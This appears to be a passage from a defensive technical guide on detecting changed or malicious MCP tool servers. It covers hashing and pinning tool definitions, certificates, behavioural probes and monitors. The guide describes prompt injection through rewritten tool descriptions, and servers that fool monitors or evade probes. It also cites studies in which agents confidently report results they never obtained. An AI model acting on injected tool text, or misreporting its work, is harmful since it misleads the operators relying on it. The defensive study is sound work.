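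The closest evidence on tool definitions comes from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They examined 9,273 past versions of 515 npm servers that they could run. By the latest version, suppliers had modified 32.5% of the tools present in the first version and removed another 22.1%. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. The study recorded the order of releases, not the time between them, so it gives no monthly rate. Still, suppliers modified or removed more than half of the original tools, which suggests that tools change far more than the registry's short descriptions show.

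Added tools matter most for a "never" property. Bharti found 861 servers that stated their number of tools in their registry description. Suppliers raised the stated number 248 times and lowered it 17 times, and one supplier raised it from eight to 27 in a day. These numbers are the suppliers' claims, not counts of the tools the servers returned. If they are roughly right, most changes in the number of tools are additions, which a reviewer has to check.

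A tool's answers can change as well, and *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose responses changed within 77 days.

Changes to remote servers leave the least trace in the registry. Google Cloud warns that the tools, parameters and descriptions on its remote MCP servers can change "at any time and without warning", even though the server's address stays the same. Afsar found that servers available only remotely grew from 42.6% to 49.7% of the registry between 14 July and 22 August 2026. Some remote servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers every week, and the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

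The operator has more control over how often local servers change, because a supplier's new version has no effect until the operator's machine installs it. Fixing the version in the configuration prevents automatic updates to the server's own code, although its dependencies can still change, as they did on the Corelight workstation. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 1,063 coding-agent setups with MCP configuration and found that 24.5% included at least one package without a fixed version. A new version can reach those setups without anyone deciding to accept it.

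There is still no monthly rate for how often live tool definitions change. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) collected 284,845 tool records, but only as a single snapshot. They plan to keep successive versions in future releases, which would make it possible to calculate a rate. Until then, an operator can save the full `tools/list` response from each of its own servers at every check and count the differences. This is also the only way to get a figure for private servers, such as the support company's ticket server.

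### Which servers to recheck first

In Bharti's test, rechecking only the servers that had changed most often would have missed most of those whose descriptions later changed. Bharti ranked known servers by how often their descriptions had changed during the first 44 days, then looked at what happened in the rest of the period. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught 19.3% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, or 21.5% if the ranking was based on the first 60 days. When servers that arrived after the ranking are included, the share caught falls to about 9% to 12%.

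A server's past changes help predict future ones. Among 3,492 servers present in both halves of the study, 13.8% of those that had changed their description in the first half did so again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 known servers had ever changed their description. The top 5% by change history, 609 servers, includes almost all of these, so anyone checking more servers would have to choose among those with no recorded changes to distinguish them. About 80% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed had no earlier change on record.

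Bharti recommends saving a fingerprint of the exact text with each verdict, rechecking as soon as the fingerprint no longer matches, and regularly sweeping the whole registry. For about 19,000 servers, changed fingerprints would trigger about 39 checks a day. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 checks a day, while a monthly sweep would add about 630. New servers need the sweep because they have no earlier verdict to compare. Bharti sells a scanning service and so has a commercial interest in rechecking, but the data and code behind the ranking result are public.

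Some of that scanner's verdicts were out of date from the start because it was reading an old copy of the registry. On 28 July, 747 of its 18,543 verdicts (4%) applied to descriptions that were no longer published, and 379 of those descriptions were already outdated when the scanner judged them. Only 13 of the 747 verdicts had expired, so expiry dates would have caught very few of them. An operator should therefore record when it fetched the data as well as when it completed the review.

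Search engines have a similar problem when they decide how often to revisit web pages. According to *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020), the best schedule often ignores pages that change too frequently, presumably because a fresh copy would soon be out of date. That makes sense for a search engine but would be dangerous for an agent. If a server changes too often to keep checking, the operator should pin its version or stop using it.

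*Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) reports that visiting every page equally often works about as well as any other schedule when all pages matter equally, but not when some matter more. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) also uses notices of change to schedule visits, and allows for errors in those notices. A schedule for re-verifying tools should be similarly cautious about MCP's change notices, which may never arrive.

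A company with 20 servers mostly avoids the budget problem that Bharti studied, because a script can fetch all 20 tool lists every day and compare their fingerprints using very little compute. At Bharti's rate, a reviewer would need to read two or three changed records a month, plus any changes that appear only in the live definitions.

A schedule matters more for slower checks, such as inspecting code or testing a tool's behaviour. The servers that could do the most damage should get these checks first. The support company should inspect the calendar server, which can write to any address, before a server that only reports the weather, even if the weather server changes every week. Servers also need more frequent checks in the first weeks after they are published.

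A server that disappears from the registry and comes back also needs a new comparison, because an approval tied to its name would otherwise carry over. Bharti recorded 778 such returns, and the record had changed in 43 of them. The data do not show whether any of these names had a new owner.

The interval between checks limits how long a change can go unnoticed. If changes arrive at random times, a monthly check finds them after 15 days on average. The malicious version of `postmark-mcp` was available for eight days before the public warning, so a monthly inspection of the installed code would have had about a 27% chance of falling within those eight days.

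## Detect changed tool definitions and code

A script that compares tool lists once a day can miss a rewritten definition for up to 24 hours. The agent's runtime is a better place to check because it usually fetches those lists more often and receives each definition before the model does. Signals from the server partly determine how soon a changed definition reaches the runtime, and the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 redesigned those signals.

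### How a runtime learns of a change

According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a runtime that wants notices of changes must now open one long-lived stream to the server with a `subscriptions/listen` request and name the kinds of notice it wants, such as `toolsListChanged`. The revision also ended the redelivery of messages lost when a stream breaks, so a runtime that reconnects should fetch the whole tool list again in case it missed a notice.

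Every response to `tools/list` must also include a number called `ttlMs`, a "time to live" in milliseconds. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* defines the list as fresh while

now < time received + `ttlMs`.

The runtime can use its saved copy of the list while that copy is fresh. Once the copy is stale, the runtime should fetch the list again the next time it needs it. A notice makes the copy stale immediately. The runtime may also fetch early if there are signs of a change, such as an error when calling a tool that no longer exists.

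The number is only a hint, because a server may change its tools before the time is up. McCaffrey (2026) proposed it in *TTL for List Results* because many runtimes and servers have trouble keeping a stream open. McCaffrey acknowledges that a malicious server could set a very long time, but considers the risk minimal because a runtime can ignore the hint or fetch again if it suspects a change. This offers little protection against a rug pull, which may give the runtime no reason to suspect a change.

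Notices also come from the server being monitored, and a hostile server can withhold them. The absence of a notice is therefore never a reason to skip a check.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python SDK's client caches lists by default, but for no more than 24 hours, whatever the server requests. A notice deletes the cached list only if the application has opened the stream, and a request made just as the notice arrives can still get the old list once. A checker can avoid these problems by requesting the list with `cache_mode="refresh"`, which always fetches it from the server.

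The specification lets a runtime keep using an expired list if it can't fetch a new one. A server that carried out tool calls but returned errors to `tools/list` could therefore keep an old list in use indefinitely. The Python client reports the error instead of using the expired list. Long lists arrive in pages. If the supplier changes something between two page requests, the combined list may have gaps or duplicates, so the checker should start again from the first page. If a server marks its list as public, a gateway may give the checker a list that it fetched for another user.

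### What a five-minute cache means

Suppose the calendar server sets `ttlMs` to 300,000, or five minutes, and sends no notices. The runtime fetches the list at 10:00, and the supplier rewrites `create_invitation` at 10:01. The runtime keeps using its saved copy until 10:05, so the change goes unnoticed for four minutes.

For an agent that is always busy, the longest delay is just under five minutes, and the average is two and a half minutes if changes come at random times. At one ticket a minute, the agent would handle two or three tickets during an average delay. If the server set the time to 24 hours, the most that the Python client allows, the agent could handle up to 1,440 tickets.

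Until the runtime fetches the new tool list, the model still reads the old definition, so hostile text in the new one can't affect it. The code that receives the model's calls may already have changed, though. The comparison of definitions has to happen after the runtime fetches the new list and before it passes the list to the model.

A separate monitor with its own schedule gives weaker protection than a runtime that checks every list it receives, because the server may send the monitor and the runtime different definitions. If a server offers a hostile definition for only one minute, and the monitor and the runtime each fetch the list every five minutes at unrelated times, the runtime has a 20% chance of receiving the hostile definition and the monitor has an 80% chance of missing it. In 16% of cases, the model would receive a definition that the monitor missed. The server could also recognise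 the monitor by its token or address and send it the old definition.

Delays add up when a tool list passes through several programs. If a gateway caches the list for five minutes and then passes it on with the same `ttlMs`, the runtime caches it for another five minutes, so a change can go unnoticed for almost ten minutes.

### Most servers don't support the revision yet

Wang and colleagues contacted their 1,000 randomly chosen registry entries without logging in, using both the old and the new opening requests. On 24 November 2026, they could determine which versions 549 entries supported, and 400 of these (73%) supported only the older protocol. Because many entries share a host, the true figure could reasonably be between 59% and 82%. Another 275 entries required a login, so their versions are unknown.

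Support is growing, but the headline figures overstate the growth because many older servers stopped responding between the two rounds. The share of servers supporting only the older protocol was 80% in October. Among the 540 entries with a known version in both rounds, that share fell from 78% to 73%. An earlier preprint by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, which Wang and colleagues cite, found the new version on 3 of 188 servers about four weeks after the revision, though it used a different sample.

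These figures show which servers can use the new signals, but they don't measure how many send notices or set a sensible `ttlMs`. With an older server, the Python client saves nothing by default, so every request for the list goes to the server. The delay then depends only on how often the runtime requests the list.

Under the revision, each request also lists what the client can do, and a server may offer different tools in response. A checker that lists different capabilities from the agent's could therefore examine the wrong set of tools. Wang and colleagues sent two different capability lists to servers that supported the revision. In November, the tool names matched in all 108 cases where both requests succeeded. They did not compare the tools' schemas, so it's still sensible for the checker to copy the agent's request exactly.

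The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have not yet settled how to treat a change to an approved server, so for now each operator has to choose. The project has a Security Interest Group, which examines security topics and passes them to the responsible teams. Its scope includes whether changes after approval are "versioning, re-approval, or security events". The classification affects who hears about a change. A new version might need only a log entry, while re-approval involves the tool's owner and a security event goes to people who investigate attacks.

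### Pinning, step by step

Pinning means accepting only the version or fingerprint that someone approved. For tool definitions, it works with old and new servers alike.

1. Select the fields to protect. These should include everything from the server that the model reads or the runtime acts on: the tool's name, title, description, full input schema and output schema, and annotations, which are labels such as "read-only".
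2. Put the fields into canonical form, which means writing the same content the same way every time. `{"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}` and `{"maxLength": 200, "type": "string"}` mean the same thing but have different hashes, so the program first sorts the entries by name.
3. Compute a hash of the result, usually with a function called SHA-256.
4. Store the hash with the approval, along with the full definition, the server's identity and the time of the fetch. Nobody can recover the old text from the hash, and a reviewer will need to see what changed.
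5. Whenever the runtime receives a list, repeat the first three steps and compare the hashes before the model sees anything. Compare them again before forwarding a call.
6. If a tool is new or its hash differs, keep the new definition away from the model and either block the tool or queue the change for review. What the agent may do in the meantime is a separate decision.

The operator must store the hashes where the agent can't change them. Otherwise an injected instruction could make an agent with shell access replace the approved hash with the hash of a malicious definition.

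### How pinning goes wrong

A checker can miss a change if it hashes only part of a tool's definition. For example, if it hashes only the main description and argument names, a supplier could put hostile instructions in an argument's description, which also reaches the model. A schema can also use the keyword `$ref` to point to a definition stored elsewhere. If the checker hashes the pointer but not the text it points to, that text can change without affecting the hash. Hashing the whole definition except for deliberately excluded fields is safer than choosing which fields to include, because the hash then also covers anything that a later MCP revision adds.

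Unstable ordering causes false alarms. The July revision recommends, but does not require, that servers return their tools in a consistent order, so the checker should match tools by server and name, not by position. Within a schema, the checker can sort a tool's list of required arguments because their order has no meaning. It should not sort a list that defines the first, second and third items of an array, because that order matters and sorting could hide a real change.

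Pinning also preserves a bad baseline, so it doesn't help with a server that was malicious from the start. The risk is greater if a program accepts whatever it receives on first connection, because nobody has read the definition. If the program loses its stored hashes, it may accept unread definitions again.

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time of the call. The runtime might fetch a matching definition at 10:00:00 and forward a call at 10:00:02. If the supplier installs new code at 10:00:01, the call runs the new code. Fetching the list before every call shortens the gap between check and call but can't eliminate it, because the runtime sends only the tool's name and arguments, and the server determines what to run.

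Many mismatches will be harmless, since suppliers often reword descriptions. Letting small edits through automatically is still risky, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting "not" from "Do not include customer details in the message" reverses the instruction. A better way to save time is to show the reviewer the old and new text side by side and keep the old text in use until they decide. A spelling correction then takes a minute to review and doesn't interrupt the agent.

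### Vercel's and Microsoft's versions

The cloud company Vercel added pinning functions to version 7.0.19 of its AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications. The code appears in the security company Socket's comparison of package versions. `fingerprintTools` hashes each tool's description, input schema and title. `detectToolDrift` compares two sets of hashes and returns the names of tools that are new, missing or different.

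The hash covers text at any depth in the input schema, so it would catch hostile instructions in an argument's description. It omits the output schema and annotations, which could matter if the runtime skips confirmation for tools labeled "read-only". The code sorts the entries of objects but not of lists, so reordering the required arguments causes a false alarm. If a developer's function generates a description, the code records only that the function exists, on the reasoning that the server doesn't control it. An operator should check this assumption, because such a function could insert text from the server.

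Vercel leaves it to the application to store the baseline and respond to changes, so upgrading to the new version provides no protection until a developer writes the code to do both.

Vercel also offers a way to keep new definitions out. Its *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* introduces `mcp-to-ai-sdk`, a program that downloads a server's tool definitions and writes them into the application's own code. The model reads only these static copies, which developers change through ordinary code review. If the supplier adds a tool that deletes records, the agent doesn't get it. Developers can also leave out tools they don't need, which reduces costs. The definitions for GitHub's MCP server alone take up about 50,000 tokens, the units of text that models process.

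Vercel says this prevents prompt injection through tool descriptions. It keeps later changes to the definitions out of the application, but any hostile text in the original definitions still gets in unless a reviewer spots it. Calls still go to the live server, and Vercel warns developers to treat its responses as untrusted. The operator also gets no warning from the static copies when the live definitions change. Such a change may be the only visible sign of new code behind a tool, so the operator should still fetch the live definitions and compare them with the copies.

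In Microsoft's draft specification *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a gateway stores the name of each tool's server and separate hashes of the tool's description and schema. If either hash differs at a later check, the gateway must report a rug pull and rate it critical.

The draft's rules for tool calls don't use that result. Before each call, the gateway checks the tool's name against lists of forbidden, permitted and sensitive tools, then checks the agent's call limit. A tool with a new definition keeps its old name, so it passes these checks unless the operator adds something to block it. The list of permitted tools is also empty by default, which permits every tool, including new ones.

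After reporting a mismatch, the gateway must also update the "stored fingerprint version". The rule is unclear about whether the new hashes replace the approved ones. If they do, the next check will find a match and the operator will get only one warning. Anyone using an implementation of the draft should test this first.

The draft also rates the same event in two ways. The rug-pull check treats a changed description as critical, but a separate drift detector gives description updates its lowest rating, "info". The drift detector rates new tools as a warning and removed tools as critical, which makes sense for a developer who wants to know which calls will stop working. For a reviewer with a "never" property to protect, these ratings are almost backwards, since new tools and rewritten descriptions are the greater danger. Because the draft itself is inconsistent, operators are likely to disagree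 as well until the Security Interest Group settles the question.

### Fingerprints of code and dependencies

When a tool's code changes but its definition doesn't, as in `postmark-mcp`, the operator has to compare the code itself to detect the change. For a local server, the operator can hash the package and all its dependencies at approval, then check that the hashes still match before each start.

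The comparison must cover the files that the machine will run, because one version number can correspond to many sets of dependencies, as it did on the Corelight workstation. The operator also needs to check new packages before installing them, because some malicious packages run code during installation. For local code, the operator can prevent changes between check and use by running the server from a read-only copy, such as a container image identified by its hash.

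Hegelich and colleagues' system checks a tool's code at every call. When someone registers a tool, the system creates a certificate containing hashes of the tool's Python bytecode (the instructions Python runs), a normalised version of its source code, and its dependencies. The certificate also limits where the code can come from and which environment variables it receives. Before interpreting a call's arguments, the system recomputes the hashes and stops if any of them differs from the certificate.

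The bytecode and source hashes detect different changes. The paper names `co_code`, the part of the bytecode that contains the instructions but not the fixed values they use. If someone changed only the address to which a tool sends copies of emails, the bytecode hash could stay the same. The source hash would reveal the change if the normalised source keeps such values. The bytecode hash helps when the running code no longer matches the source file.

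The paper reports a median decision time of 31.5 microseconds, but this covers the whole guard, in which the certificate check is optional. The method also needs access to the running code, so a customer can't apply it to a supplier's remote server.

Acharya and Gupta propose that the server's operator sign a record for each tool:

record = Sign(H(definition) ‖ version ‖ time ‖ H(dependencies)).

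H is a hash function and ‖ joins the parts. Before each call, the runtime would verify the signature, compare the definition with the approved one, and check the dependencies against a list of known good ones. It would also confirm that the version number hadn't gone down, in case the server had returned to an old version with known flaws.

This record does not include the server's own code. Version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` had a higher number than its predecessor and an unchanged definition. If the developer had signed a record for it and its dependencies had been on the list, it would have passed every check. A signature shows who published a tool, and in this case the publisher was the attacker. Acharya and Gupta estimate that the system would add less than two milliseconds to each call, but they have not built it.

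But pinning code also keeps out security fixes until someone approves them. A pinned package can become unsafe without changing, when researchers discover a flaw in it. Microsoft's draft therefore has the gateway look up packages in OSV, the public vulnerability database. If OSV is unreachable, the gateway must return an empty result, which looks the same as finding no vulnerabilities except for an entry in the error log.

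### Certificates that lapse when the tools change

A warning achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. The certificates that Zhou proposed in March 2026 act automatically. When an agent requests a protected resource, the verifier refuses in any of four cases:

- the certificate's signatures don't lead back to a trusted issuer;
- the hash of the present tools differs from the one in the certificate;
- the resource is above the agent's permitted level;
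- somebody has revoked the certificate.

These checks take very little time. On a laptop, Zhou measured 5.1 microseconds to compute the combined hash for ten tools and 51.6 microseconds for 100. The whole system, including signature checks and a signed log entry, added about 0.62 milliseconds to each tool call, most of it spent writing the log entry. Zhou puts a typical MCP call at 50 to 500 milliseconds, so the increase is at most about 1.2%.

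Zhou also tested the system on a five-agent research assistant that used real language models. The system detected all seven staged attacks, including one in which an agent gained an extra tool and one in which somebody replaced a tool's code. OAuth alone detected none. In 90 ordinary runs with 630 tool calls, the system raised no false alarms. Those runs show that unchanged tools keep producing the same hash, but not how often routine updates would stop an agent in a real company, where suppliers keep making changes.

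If the verifier gets its list of tools from a runtime that an attacker controls, the runtime can report the approved tools while using others. The list should therefore come from software that the agent can't alter, such as a gateway.

For closed-source tools, Zhou's hash covers the name, version and schema, but not the code or the tool's description in ordinary language. Unless an implementation adds the description, a supplier could rewrite this text, which the model reads, and the agent's certificate would remain valid. The support company should therefore include the full fingerprint of `create_invitation` in its agent's certificate.

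Frequent updates also take time to review. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking under 100 microseconds. The computing time is negligible, but if a person spent ten minutes reviewing each update, the reviews would take about 87 hours a year.

Zhou suggests reducing the burden with certificates that renew automatically and with wildcards such as `web_search@^2.0`. In npm's notation, this accepts any version from 2.0 up to, but not including, 3.0. Both measures weaken the protection. The wildcard `^1.0` would have accepted the malicious version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp`. Automatic renewal is safe only if it stops when the tools have changed, because Zhou requires a person or organisation to authorise every change.

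A company may not want to show its full list of tools to another company's verifier, so Zhou tested a type of signature that lets an agent prove its certificate is valid while revealing only selected parts of it. Verification took 13.8 milliseconds instead of about 0.1, which is still short compared with most tool calls.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it compares | When | What can change unnoticed |
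|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's `fingerprintTools` | Description, input schema and title | When the application calls it | Output schema, annotations and all code |
| Vercel's static definitions | Nothing, because the model keeps the approved text | Never | Everything on the live server |
| Microsoft's gateway draft | Description and schema | When the gateway runs its rug-pull check | All code |
| Acharya and Gupta's signed record | Definition, version and dependencies | Before every call | The server's own code |
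| Hegelich and colleagues' certificate | Bytecode, source and dependencies | At every call | Anything on a remote server |
| Zhou's certificate | The complete tool set, with source code for open-source tools | At each request for a protected resource | The code of closed-source tools, and possibly their descriptions |

### What the tool-integrity theorem proves

Acharya and Gupta prove a theorem about pinning. They say that a system has tool integrity if, in every possible run and for every call to a tool t,

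definition of t at the time of the call = approved definition of t.

The theorem states that tool integrity is decidable in time at most proportional to |τ| · |T|, where |τ| is the number of steps in a run and |T| is the number of tools. The proof is the pinning procedure, in which software hashes each definition at approval and compares the hashes before every call. Each comparison takes a fixed amount of time. The proof assumes that nobody can find two different definitions with the same hash.

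The definition of tool integrity covers every possible run, but the procedure checks one run as it happens. The procedure can stop the first call after a tool changes, which is what an operator needs, but it can't show in advance that a supplier will never change a tool.

The procedure also needs the current definition at each call. If the runtime uses a five-minute cache, it checks the same saved copy each time, and a match shows only that the definition was correct when last fetched. To meet the theorem's condition more closely, the runtime must fetch the list before every call, which adds another exchange with the server. Static definitions guarantee that the model reads the approved text, but the runtime can't use them to check what the server offers now.

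Most importantly, the theorem covers only a tool's definition, not what the tool does. Acharya and Gupta list detecting new code behind an identical description as an unsolved problem. They expect a solution to need formal specifications of what tools should do, reproducible builds (which let outsiders confirm that a program was made from its published source code), and monitoring of how tools behave in use. A remote server's customer can do only the monitoring without the supplier's help.

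## Test whether a tool still behaves as it did

An operator who uses a remote server can't hash the server's code, but can send it a test call and compare the response with the one recorded at approval. A test call used this way is a behavioural probe. For example, if `lookup_customer` returned a certain record for an invented test customer on day 0, it should return the same record on day 60.

### The same version can give different answers

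A tool's answers depend on its definition and its own code, but also on the data, the services behind the server and the libraries installed with it. *ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes checking every call against an approved contract. Its checks don't cover changes in behaviour that leave the declarations unchanged, which it treats as a separate problem of "semantic drift".

The census in *ProbeID* kept 16 public MCP servers at fixed versions, recorded the answers of 59 tools, and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' answers changed by more than their usual variation. Three of those tools reported the weather, so their answers should change. A fourth recommended AWS documentation pages, and its answers drifted from the recorded ones until, by day 55, they differed as much as the measure allows. Two other tools on the same server didn't change.

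The last three changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers' development kit accepts a wide range of versions of an input-checking library. The reinstallation apparently brought in a different version, which worded its error messages differently.

None of these changes was evidence of an attack. The researchers chose free, read-only servers, partly by their publishers' reputation, so other companies shouldn't expect the same rate of seven in 59. But the result does show that a tool's behaviour can change even when its version is pinned.

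Agents often fail to notice when a tool returns a wrong result. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, made tools fail during multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models flagged a problem. They did in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also flagged problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. Instructing the models to check every result made no difference. Newer models may do better, but an operator shouldn't rely on an agent to detect faulty tools without first testing whether it can. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently reporting a result it had never obtained.

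### From the first recording to a verdict

The method in *ProbeID* has five steps.

1. At approval, software generates valid test calls from the tool's input schema, including extreme values and optional fields. It sends them to the tool and stores the responses in a "bank", which held up to 512 calls per tool in the main tests.
2. The software removes fields that change every time, such as timestamps and request numbers, and writes the rest in a standard form.
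3. At a later check, it draws a secret random sample from the bank and sends those calls again.
4. It scores each new response against the recorded one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and averages the scores. If one of five simple fields has changed, the response scores 0.2.
5. If the average is low enough, it accepts the tool. Otherwise it abstains, which means that it doesn't confirm the tool and leaves the decision to a person or another check.

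The method can also choose between several candidates, for example when impostors have copied a trusted tool's description. It picks the candidate nearest to the record, but only if that candidate is clearly nearer than the runner-up. In a test with one genuine tool and eight impostors, picking the nearest candidate found the genuine tool 95.6% of the time. Methods that compared only descriptions found it 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing.

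Removing the wrong fields can hide a harmful change. The default list drops any field named `date` or `id`, so a calendar tool that started returning the wrong day in such a field would pass. In one test, cleaning the responses made 40 altered tools look identical to the originals, and 34 of them had lost a date, an identifier or a page marker. The support company should therefore choose which fields to ignore for each tool.

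The sample has to be secret because an attacker who knows the test calls can answer those correctly and alter the rest. Suppose an altered tool still gives the right answer on a share ρ of inputs. The chance that m random calls all miss the alteration is ρᵐ. For ρ = 0.9 and m = 48, that is about 0.6%. Sending more calls doesn't help if the attacker knows which ones to expect. The server can also log every call it receives, so repeated checks reveal the bank of test calls. The operator therefore needs to add new calls while it still trusts the tool.

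### How many test calls are enough

The *ProbeID* paper proves that the candidate nearest to the record is a correct one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) log(2(n + k)/δ).

Here m is the number of test calls sent to each candidate, and log is the natural logarithm. The registry has n tools, and up to k impostors may have joined it, so there are at most n + k candidates. The operator chooses δ, the acceptable chance of error. The margin, γ, is the smallest difference between a wrong candidate's average distance from the record and the genuine tool's.

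With a margin of 0.5, nine candidates and a 5% chance of error, the right-hand side is

(2/0.25) × log(18/0.05) = 8 × 5.89 = 47.1.

The operator needs 48 calls to each of the nine candidates, or 432 in total. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would raise the number of calls per candidate to 1,178. Testing 90 candidates instead of nine would raise it only from 48 to 66.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random scores is likely to be from its true value. For one candidate, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens to any of the n + k candidates is at most n + k times as large. Setting that total equal to δ gives

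ε = √(log(2(n + k)/δ) / 2m).

If ε is less than half the margin, the genuine tool's average must fall below the midpoint between the genuine tool and the nearest wrong candidate, and every wrong candidate's average must fall above that midpoint.

The guarantee holds only if the genuine tool is among the candidates, the record comes from a time when the tool was sound, the software draws the calls at random, and one response does not affect the next. The margin must also be greater than zero, which means some test calls must reach the altered behaviour. Nobody knows the margin in advance, because it depends on what the supplier or attacker changes, but an operator can instead use the formula to find the smallest change that a given number of calls is likely to detect.

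The 48 calls are enough if the software must choose a candidate. If it may abstain, it chooses only when the gap between the two nearest candidates is at least 2ε, and the proof's guarantee that it will confirm the genuine tool holds only when the margin is at least 4ε. In the example, that takes 189 calls. The 5% then limits wrong decisions as a share of all cases, including those where the software abstains. If it decided in only one case out of ten, up to half of its decisions could be wrong.

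Usually an operator has one server under a familiar name and wants to know whether it is still the same. With no runner-up to compare, the software accepts the tool if its average distance from the record is at most

s + √(log(2/δ) / 2m),

where s is the distance between two sets of answers recorded at approval. For a tool with perfectly repeatable answers, 512 calls and δ = 0.05 give a threshold of 0.06. With seven calls the threshold is 0.51, so three of the seven answers could be completely wrong and the tool would still pass. With one call the threshold is above 1, the largest possible distance, so nothing can fail. When the researchers applied a version of this rule to the census, with at most 32 calls per tool, it refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had just one recorded call.

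### Wrong answers in successful tasks

The researchers also tested the method with an agent on 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with an altered one that had the same name and tool definitions. To find wrong answers, they later repeated all of the agent's calls on the genuine server.

| Check before use | Maximum test calls per check | Wrong answers the agent received | Tasks affected | Test calls in total |
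|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Distance | 32 | 35 | 13 of 16 | 8,398 |
| Distance | 512 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Exact equality | 32 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

With 512 calls, the check cut the number of affected tasks from 15 to nine, with the same result in three repetitions. It raised no false alarms on the genuine servers. According to the benchmark's scoring, the agent completed every task with or without the check, and with or without the altered servers, so an operator who monitored only task success would have noticed neither the alterations nor any benefit from checking.

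The remaining wrong answers with the 512-call check came from two tools whose alterations no test call could reveal. One calculated the determinant of a matrix that the agent had to create and name first. The test calls used names that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error. The other converted batches of units, and the software could generate only seven different calls for it, none of which used an altered conversion. Both tools had a distance of exactly zero and would have passed any number of checks from the same bank. In the census, ten of the 35 tools with perfectly repeatable answers returned an error to every test call. A reviewer should therefore read the recorded responses before relying on them.

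Exact equality counts a response as wrong if anything in it has changed. It needed only a fifteenth as many test calls to do about as well as the distance measure, because a wrong conversion usually changed only one of several fields. Such a response scored a full point under exact equality but only a fraction of a point under the distance measure. The difference grows with the size of the response. In another test, one changed entry in a list of 40 produced a distance of only 0.002.

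The equality test works badly when harmless details vary. When the researchers added changing fields that the cleaning step didn't recognise, the equality test identified the genuine tool among four impostors in 8.3% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the distance measure. An operator can choose between the two tests by calling the tool twice with the same input when approving it. If the cleaned answers match every time, equality is the better test.

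A later study used 38 read-only tools and set its original rules before recording any responses. When an alteration affected only one input in twenty, the distance check still accepted 14 of 22 altered local tools after 512 calls. A stricter rule, added after these results were known, rejected all 14. It also rejected every legitimate update that changed an answer, so a company using it would need to review and re-record its tools more often.

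### Learning normal behaviour from live calls

Another approach is to check the agent's ordinary calls for responses that differ from earlier ones. This needs no test calls and covers the inputs the agent actually uses. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIELD, a monitor that learns what is normal from the first calls of each session. It looks for missing fields, then for unusual numbers or record counts, and it can ask a language model whether a response is plausible.

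The team tested SHIELD on 360 tasks with servers that behaved normally at first and then turned hostile. Across six models, the attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. In financial tasks, the attack success rate fell from 73.8% to 28.9%, but in code repository tasks, where responses are large and varied, it fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

Among attacks that falsified data, SHIELD did worst when the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price. These attacks still succeeded 74.0% of the time, down from 90.6%. For the support agent, the equivalent would be `lookup_customer` returning another customer's record with a normal format and size. Probes with known answers would catch this if the fault affected the test customers. An independent check that the record matches the ticket would cover every call.

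SHIELD can detect that a server has stopped returning data but can't supply the missing data, so those attacks still succeeded almost every time. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also warn that a server could change slowly enough to stay below the alarm threshold, or turn hostile early enough that its hostile behavior becomes part of the baseline. The second risk is serious for the support agent, which makes about three calls per ticket. If every ticket starts a new session, SHIELD has almost nothing to learn from, and if a server changed overnight, SHIELD would treat its new behavior as normal the next morning. The company would have to keep a baseline from the time of approval.

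On average, SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of harmless calls. If errors were independent, about 21% of tickets with three harmless calls would have at least one false alarm. The tests covered only tasks that mostly read data, so they don't show how well SHIELD would protect an agent that sends messages or makes bookings.

### Test calls that change something

A test call to `create_invitation` sends a real invitation, so 512 test calls would send 512 invitations. A tool that remembers earlier calls can also fail to match its record even when it is genuine. *ProbeID* describes a counter that adds one with each call and returns the total. When the researchers reused the same running server, the genuine counter didn't match its record, and the method abstained in all 30 trials. When they started a fresh copy for each set of calls, the method identified the genuine counter every time. Calls within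 a set still affect one another, so the method's mathematical guarantee doesn't apply.

A customer of a remote service usually can't start a fresh copy of it for testing. The support company could instead ask its calendar supplier for a test account, or send a few invitations to addresses it owns and then delete them. If the tool's cleaned answers are perfectly repeatable, a single mismatch is enough reason for a review. Ten random calls would then have a 99.9% chance of detecting a change that affects half of all inputs, but only a 40% chance of detecting one that affects 5% of them.

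Test calls should include some that the tool must refuse. In one *ProbeID* experiment, an altered tool returned a protected record for any access token, and only calls with invalid tokens revealed the change. For the support agent, the company should open a test ticket, ask for the record behind another test ticket, and confirm that the ticket server still refuses. This test would not detect a tool that also accepted a secret token known only to the attacker.

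### Answers that should change

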